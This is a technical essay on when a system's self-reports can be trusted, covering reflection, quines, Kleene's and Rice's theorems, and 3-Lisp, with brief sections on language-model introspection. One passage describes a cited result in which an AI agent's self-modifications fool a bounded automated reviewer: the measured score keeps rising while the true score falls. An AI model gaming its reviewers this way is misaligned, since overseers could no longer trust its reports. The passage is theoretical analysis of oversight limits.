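# Trustworthy self-reports from programs that can read their own state

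## The question and the terms it needs

A self-report is a statement that a system outputs about its own code, state, reasoning or behaviour. For example, an operating system displays how much memory is free, a debugger (a tool for watching a program while it runs) displays the value of a variable, and a chatbot can follow an answer with an account of how it reached that answer. People cannot inspect their own brains directly, but a designer can let a program read every byte of its instructions and data in memory. Even with that access, a program can easily describe itself wrongly. The question is therefore how a system must be built before anyone has good reason to believe its self-reports.

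Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from computational reflection, the branch of programming-language research that studies programs that can reason about their own execution. Demers and Malenfant (1995), in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*, trace the branch to Brian Cantwell Smith's work in the early 1980s. Smith, in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), set out to design a language whose programs could inspect their own execution and change it midway. Although truthful reports were not his main aim, the design had to include something that keeps a program's description of itself true, because a program that changes itself based on a false description is likely to break.

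### One sentence, four programs

A program might keep a counter, a number in memory that rises by one whenever some event occurs, and have a routine that prints a sentence about it. Here are four ways to write that routine, all of which print "the counter is 7" on the user's screen.

- Direct reading: the routine fetches the number in the counter and prints it.
- Fixed string: the routine prints words that the programmer typed in, and never looks at the counter, which happens to stand at 7.
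- Stale copy: the routine fetches its number from a copy that the program made when the counter stood at 7. Two more events have occurred since.
- Altered reading: the routine correctly fetches 8 from the counter, and a later step subtracts one before printing.

| Routine | Counter stands at | Number printed | Number printed if the counter stood one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 7 | 7 | 8 |
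| Fixed string | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stale copy | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Altered reading | 8 | 7 | 8 |

A report is *accurate* when it matches what it describes. The direct reading and the fixed string are accurate; the stale copy and the altered reading are not. A report is *grounded* when the system produced it because of the thing it describes, and would have produced a different report if that thing had been different. The last column of the table tests for this, and the direct reading and the altered reading pass. A report can have one property without the other. The fixed string is accurate even though the counter has no effect on it, and the altered reading is inaccurate even though it depends on the counter.

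Researchers who study language models now use the two words in the same sense. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly outputs that it is "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts both criteria.

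The table simplifies both the stale copy and the altered reading. The stale copy's number came from the counter two events ago, so the sentence would be accurate and grounded as a report of what the counter held then, but it is neither as a report of the counter now. With the altered reading, a listener who knows about the subtraction can add one and recover the true count. If the later step instead printed 7 for every value from 7 upwards, nobody could recover the count from a printed 7. Grounding therefore comes in degrees, because an alteration can preserve all of the information or very little of it.

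A user who sees only the screen cannot tell the four programs apart. A report is *trustworthy* when a listener has good reason to rely on it, because something known about the system makes its reports accurate. The direct reading is a good report, but the user has no more reason to believe it than to believe the stale copy. The routine's source code would supply a reason, provided the machine runs that code. So would a test in which someone sets the counter to 20, runs the routine, and sees whether the screen shows 20. One such test exposes all three faulty routines, though it would not expose a routine that works properly only during tests.

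A report can be trustworthy without being grounded. If the counter starts at 7 and no instruction in the program changes it, the fixed string is always right, and a user who knows this can rely on it. If someone later adds a line that increments the counter, the program will still print the same string after the value has changed, and the user can no longer rely on it.

### What an interpreter keeps track of

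A program can easily report on a counter because the programmer put it among the program's own data. But much of the state that matters during a run is in the *interpreter*, the program or process that carries out another program. (Smith calls it the processor, to distinguish it from interpretation in the sense of assigning meanings.) Much of the research on reflection was done in Lisp, a family of languages that is convenient for showing what an interpreter keeps track of. Lisp puts the operator before the things it operates on, so `(+ 2 (* 3 x))` means 2 + 3x. In this example, x is 4.

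The interpreter starts with the whole expression, which is an addition. It cannot add yet because the second operand is itself an expression, so it sets the addition aside and starts on `(* 3 x)`. The operand x is not yet a number either, so the interpreter looks it up in the *environment*, the record of which value each variable name has at a given moment, and finds 4. It multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, then returns to the addition and gets 14.

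The *continuation* holds the work that the interpreter set aside. It represents everything the program still has to do once the current step returns. *Evaluation Model*, a chapter in the manual for Racket, a present-day Lisp dialect, writes a continuation as the surrounding expression with a hole in it. While the interpreter looks up x, the continuation is `(+ 2 (* 3 []))`. Once 4 fills the hole and the multiplication begins, only `(+ 2 [])` remains. In a longer program, the continuation would also include whatever work remained after the addition returned 14.

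A piece of code has no definite effect without an environment. The online edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* at Source Academy gives an example in which the name x has the value 3 in one environment and 7 in another, and concludes that an expression has no meaning by itself. Likewise, a self-report such as "x is 4" is true or false only relative to a particular environment.

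Evaluating `(+ 2 (* 3 x))` in an ordinary Lisp uses an environment and a continuation, but gives the program no access to either. Smith points out that these are notions from the theory of Lisp, and most Lisp programs never deal with them.

### Tying a description to what it describes

To *reify* something is to turn part of the interpreter's hidden state into data that the program can handle. Suppose a Lisp dialect lets a program do this just after the multiplication returns 12. The program receives a list that pairs x with 4 and a function that adds 2 to any number it is given. It can then print a true sentence about either, or it can use them, for instance by calling the function with 100 instead of 12 and finishing with 102. Demers and Malenfant distinguish introspection, which is observing one's own state, from intercession, which is changing that state or the way the interpreter treats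 the program.

A system's *self-representation* consists of the structures inside it that stand for aspects of that system. A reified environment is part of one, but so is the out-of-date copy of the counter. A self-representation is therefore easy to have, and the important question is how it is connected to the system. Smith requires three things: an account of the system inside the system, a systematic connection between the account and the system, and a vantage point from which the program can examine its own running without disrupting it.

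The connection is what bears on truth, and Smith requires it to run both ways. He compares it to a magic kingdom where any cake yields its recipe and vice versa. His more practical illustration is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs to know what she was doing at the moment of the accident, not just have a general description of herself, and a better theory of paddling is useless to her until it changes how she paddles.

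A system and its self-representation have a *causal connection* when a change in either one changes the other. Maes, in *Computational reflection* (1988), gives the example of a robot arm whose controlling program holds structures that represent the arm's position. If an outside force moves the arm, the structures change to match, and if the program changes the structures, the arm moves to match. Maes infers that a causally connected system always has an accurate representation of its domain, even when that domain is the system itself. The inference is correct, but it nearly restates the definition. The representation is only as accurate as the connection, which someone has to build. If the arm's sensor breaks, the connection is lost and the stored position can drift from the real one.

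A program can do without the sensor when it describes its own state. If the interpreter runs the program using the same structures that describe it, the description always matches the program's state, and Demers and Malenfant remark that the causal connection then comes "for free". Smith gives the familiar example of stack frames, the blocks of memory in which a machine keeps track of procedure calls in progress. They describe the state of the process, if rather inelegantly, and they are always available and always true because the process could not run without them. His own language, 3-Lisp, gets its causal connection by running selected procedures inside the interpreter.

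Python long did the opposite and returned copies. Up to version 3.12, a debugger that fetched a function's local variables received a dictionary built from the array that held the values. *PEP 667*, a Python design document (Shannon and Gao, 2021), describes the results. A function could set x to 1, write 2 into the dictionary, print x, and still get 1. Worse, a debugger that wrote an old dictionary back to the array could wipe out newer values. Python 3.13 fixed this by making the frame attribute `f_locals` a live view, so a change to either the view or the variables immediately appears in the other. A related function, `locals()`, still returns a snapshot when a function calls it, which does little harm if the programmer knows it is a snapshot. Shannon and Gao kept this behavior because the rule was the easiest to explain and remember.

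Because changes to the description also change the system, a mistaken self-report can become true. Suppose a program with a full two-way link mistakenly writes "x is 9" into its self-representation while x is 4. The link then changes x to 9. The representation is now accurate, but only because the system changed to match it, so a listener can't learn from it that x was 4.

### Four places where a report can fail

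A program with permission to read all of its memory may still output a false or useless report, and the problem may arise in any of four places.

A program may be able to read every bit of its memory and still have no structure that represents some part of its state, such as the work that remains. Smith calls such a feature *absorbed*, meaning that the machinery uses it without making it explicit. Maes compares several Lisp interpreters written in Lisp, each of which could serve as a program's account of itself. One passes the continuation, which represents the remaining work, as an explicit value. Another spells out how the interpreter treats each type of expression but leaves the continuation implicit in its own pattern of calls, so a program with only that account of itself cannot refer to what it still has to do. Maes adds that there is always some kernel that a system cannot make explicit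 and modify.

A self-report can also go wrong because it applies the wrong concept to a state that was read correctly. A routine can read a counter perfectly and print "7 requests served" when the counter tallies failed requests. Putnam's *Robots* (1964) describes a subtler case, in which a community of robots know nothing of their own wiring. When an internal switch called flip-flop 72 is on, a robot may output "it looks red". The report depends on the flip-flop and is correct by the community's standards, but the robot has no concept of a flip-flop. It could reasonably assert that flip-flop 72 is on only after the robots had worked out a theory of their own construction. A state can therefore cause a report without supplying the right terms for describing that state. The robots also have no way to say that something merely seems to look red. Putnam attributes the apparent infallibility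 of "it looks red" to this feature of their language rather than to any "direct" access, and such infallibility is of little use to an engineer who wants to know about the flip-flop.

A system can also hold a correct self-representation but output something else, because the path from the reading to the output may be faulty or deliberately distorted. The stale copy is a fault. The subtraction in the altered reading may be a programmer's mistake, or someone may have added it on purpose because a lower number looks better. The counter and the program's access to it would be the same in both cases.

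Finally, the listener may have no way to check whether a report is a direct reading or a fixed string, because both put identical words on the screen. Source code answers the question only if the machine is running that code, and if the evidence for that is another statement from the same machine, the listener has to check that statement too.

Nine kinds of systems test these points one by one. A program that contains its own source, and two families of reflective Lisp dialects, test how much a system can make available to itself and in whose concepts. In debuggers for optimised code, a long path separates the description from the running program. Hardware that proves its state to another machine serves a distant listener who cannot look inside. Agents that must prove their own reasoning sound, and reasoners that assign probabilities to their own probabilities, are themselves the listeners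 who need a reason to believe. The remaining two cases are language models. No designer wrote a self-representation for them, so experimenters have to find out whether the model has one, what it covers, and whether it affects the words the model produces.

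## A program that contains its own source code

A program cannot contain a complete copy of its own text, even though the text does not change while the program runs and so ought to be the easiest thing for the program to describe. The copy would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on without end. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) state as a lemma that a finite string cannot contain an exact copy of itself as a proper part, because a proper part is shorter than the whole. Programmers avoid the regress by storing instructions for producing the text instead of the text itself.

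### Building a quine

A *quine* is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. Putting the source code inside a print instruction doesn't work, because the resulting program is always longer than the text it prints. In Python, for example, `print('hello')` prints only `hello`, and a program that prints `print('hello')` needs another print instruction around that.

A template solves the problem. In Python, `%r` marks a blank that the program will fill with some value in quotation marks, `%%` produces a single percent sign, and `a % b` fills the blank in `a` with `b`. This line is a quine:

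```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The program first stores the template `s = %r; print(s %% s)` under the name `s`. Then it fills the template's blank with the template itself and prints the result. The output consists of `s = `, the template in quotation marks, and `; print(s % s)`. Together, these match the original line character for character.

The program uses the template twice, once as a layout to fill in and once as a string to copy. John von Neumann had the same idea in the late 1940s for a machine that builds machines like itself. His design has a constructor that follows a blueprint, a copier that duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller that runs the two in turn. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself, which avoids an infinite regress. Zhang and colleagues match each of these components to a component of a quine.

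A program can do other things with its text besides print it. This one rebuilds the text under the name `me` and prints its length:

```
s = 's = %r; me = s %% s; print(len(me))'; me = s % s; print(len(me))
```

It prints 69, the number of characters in the line. In *Machine Self-Reference*, John Case, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, illustrates the general case with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a board. The robot can see its whole mechanism in the mirror, copy it onto the board, and then use the copy for anything an algorithm can do.

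Unlike the robot, which inspects its mechanism, the quine reconstructs its text from the template without reading the text itself. The result is correct only because the programmer made the template match the rest of the line. If someone adds a comment to the end of the line, the program still prints 69 although the line is now longer. The report was accurate before the change, but no causal connection kept it accurate. A program that rewrites itself therefore has to update its description too. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a self-modifying program edits its working part and then generates a new description from the edited version.

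### Kleene's second recursion theorem

The quine above relies on Python's way of filling in templates, but quines are possible in every general-purpose language. The logician Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938, before modern programming languages existed. Moschovakis notes in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated and fully proved the result in two lines of a short note.

Write `run(p, x)` for the output of program p on input x. Take any program p that expects two inputs, a program's text and some data d. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program e, which needs only d, such that for every d

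```
run(e, d) = run(p, e, d)
```

On input d, e does what p would do if given both e's text and d. A programmer can therefore write p as if it will receive its own text as an input, and the theorem provides a self-contained program that behaves that way. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) gives two examples. If p ignores d and outputs the text it received, e is a quine. If p outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, e outputs 1 when given its own text and 0 when given anything else.

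The proof needs one routine, `fill(p, a)`, which builds an input into a program. It takes a two-input program p and a value a, and returns the text of a one-input program that behaves like p with a as its first input. Jones's version deletes the first variable from the line where p reads its inputs, and adds a line that sets that variable to a.

Now write a program t with two inputs, q and d. It computes `fill(q, q)`, then runs p on the result and d. Let e be `fill(t, t)`. Then

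```
run(e, d) = run(fill(t, t), d)      by the choice of e
          = run(t, t, d)            because fill builds in the first input
          = run(p, fill(t, t), d)   because that is what t does
          = run(p, e, d)            by the choice of e
```

The expression `fill(t, t)` fills the blank in t with t itself, as `s % s` does with s in the quine.

It follows that if an algorithm can answer a question about program texts, such as how many loops a text contains, then some program can accurately answer that question about its own text. Whether a program can also know that its conclusions are true is a separate question. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs a machine that knows its own code but, in exchange, does not know that what it knows is true. This trade-off is related to Löb's theorem, which concerns what a proof system can prove about itself.

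Kleene's construction can be slow. Jones describes an experiment by Amtoft and colleagues in which a program computed the factorial of n by running its own text through an interpreter. The interpreter interpreted itself n levels deep, so the running time grew exponentially with n. The experimenters then added a constant, written `*`, whose value is the text of the running program, and a direct way to call the interpreter that was already running. With these additions, the running time grew only in proportion to n. The interpreter needs the program's text to run it, so `*` is always available and correct. If a comment were added to the program, `*` would include it, but the quine's template would not.

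### What the text does not yield

Users usually care more about what a program will do than about how its text is written. A property of what a program does is called a *semantic property*. For example, whether a program ever prints anything is a semantic property, but whether its text contains the word `print` is not. In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem: if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. A program that has its own text therefore has all the input such an algorithm would need, but no such algorithm to run on it.

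The theorem implies that nobody can write a routine that correctly reports what a program is about to do, whatever program it is placed in. A true report about one particular program may still be easy. For example, the program that prints 69 could first print "I am about to print one number and stop", and the sentence would be correct.

To see why, suppose someone offers a routine called `predict`, which is supposed to take the text of any program without inputs and output what that program will print. Kleene's theorem allows the following program, whose text includes the whole of `predict`:

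```
me = (the text of this program)
if predict(me) == '0':
    print('1')
else:
    print('0')
```

If `predict` outputs 0, the program prints 1. If `predict` outputs anything else, the program prints 0. If `predict` runs forever, the program prints nothing and there is no prediction. `predict` fails in every case. *Computational Theory of Biological Function I* calls such a program SPITE and notes that it is slightly bigger and slower than the predictor inside it. A better predictor doesn't help, because anyone can build a new SPITE around it.

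A small change turns this into a proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose an algorithm could decide some semantic property. Given one program that has the property and one that lacks it, we can write a new program that runs the algorithm on its own source code. The new program then imitates the program that lacks the property if the answer is yes, and the one that has it if the answer is no. The algorithm's answer about the new program is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm can exist.

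In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to automated reviewers that accept or reject an AI agent's proposed changes to itself. They construct a change that is an improvement if the reviewer rejects it but not if the reviewer accepts it, and formalise the result in the proof checker Lean. A reviewer that flips coins, always finishes, and errs with probability at most one third is also impossible, because an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of flips and calculate which verdict is more likely. That program would be a perfect reviewer without randomness, which the argument has already ruled out.

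Limits on prediction remain even when programs cannot run forever, as no real program can. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives every decision-making program a time limit and counts a failure to answer in time as a No. Every decision is then computable, but Lloyd shows that any general method of predicting the decisions must sometimes take longer than the limit. The proof uses numbered lists of the programs and problems, and a new program that decides problem k by reversing program k's decision on it. If the prediction method always finished within the limit, the new program would too, so it would be on the list. But on the problem with its own number, it would have to decide the opposite of what it decides. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) builds the same contradiction into the control protocol of a quantum experiment,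 where a predictor must forecast a recorded outcome by a deadline. The paper attributes the predictor's failure to self-reference, not to quantum randomness.

Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. This is too strong as a general claim, because his proof concerns methods that must work for all deciders and shows a delay only for some decisions. His own anecdote illustrates this limit. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known he would.

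The diagonal argument rules out a self-predictor that works in every program, is always correct, and answers before the program acts. Useful self-predictors are still possible if any one of these requirements is dropped. A program that need not answer in advance can run itself step by step and report the outcome. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) conjectures that for most programs there is no fundamentally different way to obtain the output, although nobody has proved this. A predictor that may output "I don't know" can avoid ever being wrong. A predictor for a restricted class of programs can be perfect. Jones describes a small language without loops or tests, in which every program finishes in a fixed time, so simulation always gives the answer.

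Moser and colleagues likewise recover a reliable reviewer by limiting how many proposed changes it considers and how many steps it judges each one on. But the reviewer is reliable only about what happens within those steps. They also construct a series of changes in which the score over those steps rises every time while the true score falls.

An outside observer can predict even SPITE by running `predict` on its text and reversing the result. This works because SPITE reacts to the output of `predict`, not to the observer's conclusion.

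### A memory that has to describe itself

A program's source code stays the same during a run, but the contents of its memory keep changing. A quine has no information about the current value of a variable or how far execution has progressed. To get that information, a program needs access to its interpreter's state, which Smith's language 3-Lisp provides. But a complete description of memory also has to be stored somewhere.

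A machine with 16 bits of memory in total, including the space for its program and any report it produces, can be in 2^16 = 65,536 states. If it reserves 8 bits for a report on its state, only 256 reports are possible, so an average of 256 states share each one, and the report cannot show which of them the machine is in. To give every state a different report, the machine would need all 16 bits, leaving no room for a program, a counter or anything else. More memory does not help, because a 32-bit machine has 2^32 states to tell apart.

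Writing the report also changes the memory. If the machine writes its 8-bit report over 8 bits that held something else, it destroys part of what it was meant to describe. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) likewise argues that in physics, an observer inside a system has to interact with what it inspects, and that the interaction alters both.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a general version of the limit. An observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of the system's present states, whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it develops deterministically or by chance. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, restates the theorem using a map from each state of the whole system to the state of the observer inside it. The observer cannot tell two states of the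 system apart if they map to the same observer state, and every non-trivial case has at least one such pair. Mayburov says this happens in classical systems because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system, which is also the reason in the 16-bit example.

A quine avoids this limit because its text is repetitive. Most of the second half repeats the first, so a short recipe can generate all of it. Memory contents can be compressed in the same way if the machine uses only some of its possible states. Suppose the program of the 16-bit machine always keeps the upper 8 bits identical to the lower 8. Only 256 states can then occur, and the upper 8 bits are a complete report on the memory, themselves included. The report is correct only while the two halves match, so an electrical fault that flips one of the upper bits makes it wrong.

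A machine can also report on only part of its state, as when an operating system displays the amount of free memory. Or it can pause and copy all 16 bits to a disk, although the copy is out of date once the machine resumes. Breuer's theorem still applies, because the machine and the disk together form a larger system that cannot hold a full description of itself. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* describes a similar regress with people, in which a second observer can check the first but then has the same problem with their own state.

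Replay saves storage but takes more time. If a machine is deterministic, an engineer can record its starting state and every later input, start a second machine from the same state with the same inputs, and stop it at any step they want to inspect. The second machine then has the same full state the first had at that step.

In practice, few errors in self-reports come from lack of space. Few people want a report of every bit, and a machine with gigabytes of free memory can still print an outdated counter value.

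### Self-simulation as a definition of introspection

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to define machine introspection as a program simulating its own code for at most T steps, where T is a set limit. The whole process stops after T steps of the outer simulation. Otherwise, each simulated program would start simulating itself in turn, and the process might never end. In their full design, an evaluator scores the record of the simulated run, and a modifier uses the score to rewrite the code. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system needs this arrangement to keep improving itself without outside help.

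Their notation has a gap. They use a version of Kleene's theorem that requires a function that turns programs into programs, but their appendix defines the simulator's output as a record of a run paired with the program's text. The two-input version of the theorem closes the gap. Let p be a program that simulates the text it receives for T steps and outputs the record. The theorem then gives a program that does this to its own text.

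Such a program exists, but it can predict little of its current run. It has to rebuild its text and then simulate T steps one at a time, which takes more than T steps. By the time the record is ready, the program has already gone through every step in it. Simulation is more useful for predicting what the program would do with an input it has not yet received, provided the answer appears within T steps.

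Zhang and colleagues also claim that current language models lack complete introspection. They base this on their assessment of how the models are built and say that it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They give three reasons, which are not equally strong.

One is access. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own. The weights also take up far more space than the text a model can process at once. Both points are fair for a model on its own. However, a computer stores each weight as a finite string of bits and can copy it exactly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model could only ever describe its weights approximately, because they are numerical and not symbolic, but that conclusion does not follow. If an operator gave a model the file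 that holds its weights and a computer to run them on, the model could run a copy of itself, just as the constant `*` gives a program its own text. Zhang and colleagues would count this as outside help, since their theorem about the structure a self-modifying system needs assumes that nobody supplies the system with its own code.

Another reason is that a standard model produces each piece of text in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. A model can carry out more steps by writing out intermediate reasoning and reading it back, but Zhang and colleagues object that this repeats operations on words and does not simulate what the weights do. They conclude that models cannot provide the unbounded recursion that true introspection requires, but their own definition requires only T steps. Many useful self-reports also require no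 simulation. For example, a routine that prints a counter only has to fetch the number.

The remaining reason is that a model's self-reports may not be grounded, and this matters most for whether anyone should believe them. A model that outputs "I am uncertain about this answer" may be reproducing what people tend to write in similar contexts, regardless of what is happening inside it. The theory of computation cannot determine whether it is, and the experiments that Zhang and colleagues review have produced conflicting results. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had trained on examples of that behaviour. In another, models showed no such advantage when reporting on their own knowledge of language. A model that cannot simulate itself might still report a particular internal state correctly because that state caused the report, so experimenters have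 to test each kind of report separately.

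## 3-Lisp, a language whose programs can read their interpreter's state

A designer can link a system to its description of itself so that a whole class of its self-reports is true, instead of testing each kind of report afterwards. The strongest example is 3-Lisp, a Lisp dialect that Smith developed for his doctorate at MIT and described in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982). A 3-Lisp program can interrupt itself at any point, receive its interpreter's current environment and continuation as ordinary data, and inspect or change them.

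Of Smith's three requirements (an embedded account, a connection and a vantage point), programmers already knew how to supply the account.

### Why a model of the interpreter is not enough

A *metacircular interpreter* is an interpreter for a language, written in that language. Lisp programmers can write one in about a page, because Lisp programs are made of data that other Lisp programs can take apart. According to *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983), a metacircular interpreter must compute the same result as the language's real interpreter for every expression. If Lisp turns `(+ 2 2)` into 4, the metacircular interpreter must also produce 4 when it receives `(+ 2 2)` as data.

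A program that contains a metacircular interpreter therefore contains a correct account of how Lisp works, but that account isn't connected to the program's current run. Suppose the program gives x the value 3, then uses its metacircular interpreter to look up x. The interpreter won't find x, because it keeps its own environment. Commands run by the metacircular interpreter don't affect the outer program either. If it reaches an instruction to quit, only the program it is interpreting stops.

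Smith concludes that the two interpreters agree only over whole computations, and that a programmer cannot freely mix code meant for one with code meant for the other. He compares the self-descriptions in traditional Lisps to a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that the story applies to him. In a later book, *Computational Reflections*, Smith adds that even a general modelling system does not become reflective when it is used to model itself.

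### Asking whether a variable has a value

One of Smith's short examples is a procedure called BOUND, which reports whether a variable currently has a value. An ordinary procedure can't do this, because the interpreter works out the arguments before it calls the procedure. If x is 3, the procedure receives 3 and has no way to tell that it came from a variable. If x has no value, an error occurs before the procedure even starts. Many Lisps supply a built-in test for this reason, but a 3-Lisp user can write one:

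```
(define BOUND
  (lambda reflect [[name] env cont]
    (if (bound-in-env name env)
        (cont '$T)
        (cont '$F))))
```

The word `lambda` creates a procedure, and `reflect` marks it as a *reflective procedure*, which runs one level up, as part of the interpreter running the program. A reflective procedure always receives three things: its arguments exactly as the programmer wrote them, the environment, and the continuation. The symbols `$T` and `$F` stand for true and false.

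Suppose a user types `(let [[x 3]] (BOUND x))`, which gives x the value 3 and then calls BOUND. The call proceeds as follows.

1. The interpreter's main procedure, NORMALISE, receives the expression `(BOUND x)`, an environment that pairs x with 3, and a continuation that only has to print the result.
2. The expression is a procedure call, so NORMALISE passes it to another procedure, REDUCE, which handles calls.
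3. REDUCE looks up the name BOUND and finds a procedure marked as reflective.
4. REDUCE calls that procedure at once, giving it the unprocessed argument x, the environment and the continuation.
5. BOUND searches the environment for x and finds it.
6. BOUND passes `'$T` to the continuation, which prints `$T`.

The quotation mark in `'$T` is needed because BOUND runs as part of the interpreter, where the user's expressions are data. BOUND therefore passes the expression `$T` itself.

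If the user types only `(BOUND x)`, and x has no value, the first four steps are the same, but the search finds no entry for x in the environment, so the continuation prints `$F`. The only thing that has changed is whether x has a value, and the report has changed with it, as a grounded report should.

BOUND also has the vantage point that Smith required. Its own variables, such as `name` and `env`, belong to a separate environment one level up. If the user's program has given `name` no value, `(BOUND name)` returns `$F`, even though running BOUND gives a value to its own variable called `name`. Without this separation, running the check would change the answer. Smith notes that the debuggers of the time had no such protection, and programmers had to make them "tiptoe around" their own stack frames.

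The continuation is just as real as the environment. Smith defines a reflective procedure, `scheme-catch`, that saves its continuation under a name the user chooses. A simplified version of his example is

```
(+ 2 (scheme-catch punt (* 3 (punt 15))))
```

When `scheme-catch` starts, the remaining work is to add 2 to the value it returns. `scheme-catch` saves this remaining work, called the continuation, under the name `punt`. The interpreter then starts on the multiplication and reaches `(punt 15)`, which abandons the multiplication and passes 15 directly to the saved continuation, so the answer is 17 instead of 47. The program received a description of its remaining work and, by using it, changed what happened.

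### The line that makes the connection

All of this depends on one line of the interpreter. In outline, REDUCE works like this:

```
find the procedure that the call names
if the procedure is marked reflective:
    call it now, with the arguments, environment and continuation
otherwise:
    work out the arguments
    if the procedure is built in, apply it
    if not, work through its body step by step
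```

The third line of this outline is line 18 in Smith's printed listing:

```
(↓(de-reflect proc!) args env cont)
```

`proc!` is the interpreter's data structure for the procedure that the user called. The function `de-reflect` removes the reflective mark so that the procedure does not move up another level. The arrow `↓` returns the procedure that the data structure stands for. The variables `args`, `env` and `cont` hold the interpreter's working state.

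The interpreter works through the body of an ordinary procedure as text. At line 18, it instead calls the user's procedure as if that procedure were part of the interpreter. A metacircular interpreter without this line also has variables called `env` and `cont`, but the program it runs cannot reach them. Smith calls line 18 the essence of 3-Lisp. The interpreter calls reflective procedures only at this line, so every reflective procedure must accept exactly those three inputs.

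The arrow solves a problem that is easier to see in machine code. *3-lisp*, an account of running Smith's original program on a modern Lisp system, gives the example of an interpreter that simulates the same kind of processor it runs on. The interpreter has to store the simulated processor's memory in its own, usually at different addresses. If the simulated program contains a subroutine at address 500, the interpreter can't jump to its own address 500 to run it. It has to translate between the two levels, and even a correct starting address may not be enough, because the subroutine might not occupy one continuous block of the interpreter's memory.

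Traditional Lisps translate between levels inconsistently, because they evaluate both the numeral `3` and the quoted numeral `'3` to the numeral 3. In *Computational Reflections*, Smith shows how this makes a self-description wrong. Suppose a programmer wants to record that the numeral 3 represents the number three, and writes `(REPRESENTS '3 3)`. Ordinary evaluation replaces `'3` with 3, so the statement now means that 3 represents itself.

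Smith therefore first designed a non-reflective dialect, 2-Lisp, which separates what an expression stands for from what the interpreter returns for it. In 2-Lisp and 3-Lisp, `'3` remains `'3` until a program explicitly removes the quotation. This lets a program describe its own expressions without confusing them with the things they stand for, but it makes the language laborious to use. Smith later judged 3-Lisp unusable in practice and unintelligible to the computer scientists he wrote it for.

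### An endless stack of interpreters

BOUND runs as part of the interpreter, which is itself a 3-Lisp program and so needs an interpreter to run it. In 3-Lisp, a second copy of the same interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end. This stack is called a *reflective tower*. Following des Rivières, we call the user's program level 0. Level 1 is the interpreter that runs it, level 2 is the interpreter that runs level 1, and so on.

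Short towers of interpreters are common. In des Rivières's example, a BASIC program runs on a BASIC interpreter written in machine code, which runs on microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside some processors. The tower ends there, and each layer uses a different language. In 3-Lisp, every level from 1 upwards runs the same text in the same language, but has its own environment and continuation.

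The extra levels matter because reflective procedures can call other reflective procedures. Suppose a reflective procedure has a parameter called `name` and its body includes the call `(BOUND name)`. The body runs at level 1, so this time BOUND runs at level 2 and searches the environment that level 2 keeps for level 1. It returns `$T`, because `name` has a value there. A program can thus inspect its own run, the procedure doing the inspecting, and so on up the tower.

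Smith defines the tower as a limit. He starts from 2-Lisp and imagines a version in which a metacircular interpreter runs every user program, then one in which a second copy of the interpreter runs the first, and so on indefinitely. Line 18 connects the levels. He leaves open whether all the levels run at once or a single process steps between them, because the behaviour would be the same either way.

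### Running the tower on a finite machine

No machine can run infinitely many interpreters, but almost all of them do nothing that depends on the user's program. Des Rivières calls a level "boring" if the only code it processes is the standard text of the interpreter. He defines a program's *degree of introspection* as the lowest number such that every level above it is boring.

| Program | Highest level at which the user's own code runs | Degree |
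|---|---|---|
| A program made only of the interpreter's standard code | None | 0 |
| A program that sorts a list | 0 | 1 |
| A program that calls BOUND | 1 | 2 |
| A program whose reflective procedure calls BOUND | 2 | 3 |

Suppose an engineer has a conventional interpreter, written in another language, that can handle programs of degree 1. To run a program of degree 3, the engineer can place two real copies of the 3-Lisp interpreter between the program and the conventional one. The degree is usually unknown in advance, but the conventional interpreter can start with no copies and restart the program with one more whenever it meets something it can't handle. It must record the program's input and output so that it can replay them after a restart. The method works for every program of finite degree, but each added copy may slow the program by a factor of ten or more.

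In a later draft with the same title, Des Rivières (1984) avoids the restart by shifting between levels. The conventional interpreter normally does the work of level 1. When it reaches a reflective procedure, it constructs the state level 2 would have if it had been running from the start, then does the work of level 2 instead.

The implementation can construct that state because of how the 3-Lisp interpreter is written. In `(f (g x))`, the continuation grows while g runs, because it must record that f is still to be called. A call that is the last thing a procedure does adds nothing to the continuation. NORMALISE, REDUCE and the other main procedures of the interpreter call one another only in this final position, so no unfinished work builds up while level 2 runs them. Each time level 1 enters one of these procedures, level 2 has the same continuation it had at the start, which is to print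 the result and wait for more input. An untouched level holds only this standard continuation and its own level number, so the implementation can create the level when a program first needs it.

For the call to BOUND, the implementation begins with a record containing only the number 2, the lowest level it has not yet created. When it reaches BOUND and finds that the procedure is not part of the standard interpreter, it creates level 2's standard continuation, changes the record to 3, and runs the body of BOUND as level 2 would. If the code later calls the standard NORMALISE procedure, the implementation can do that procedure's work directly instead of interpreting its code. It then saves level 2's continuation in the record and goes back to acting as level 1.

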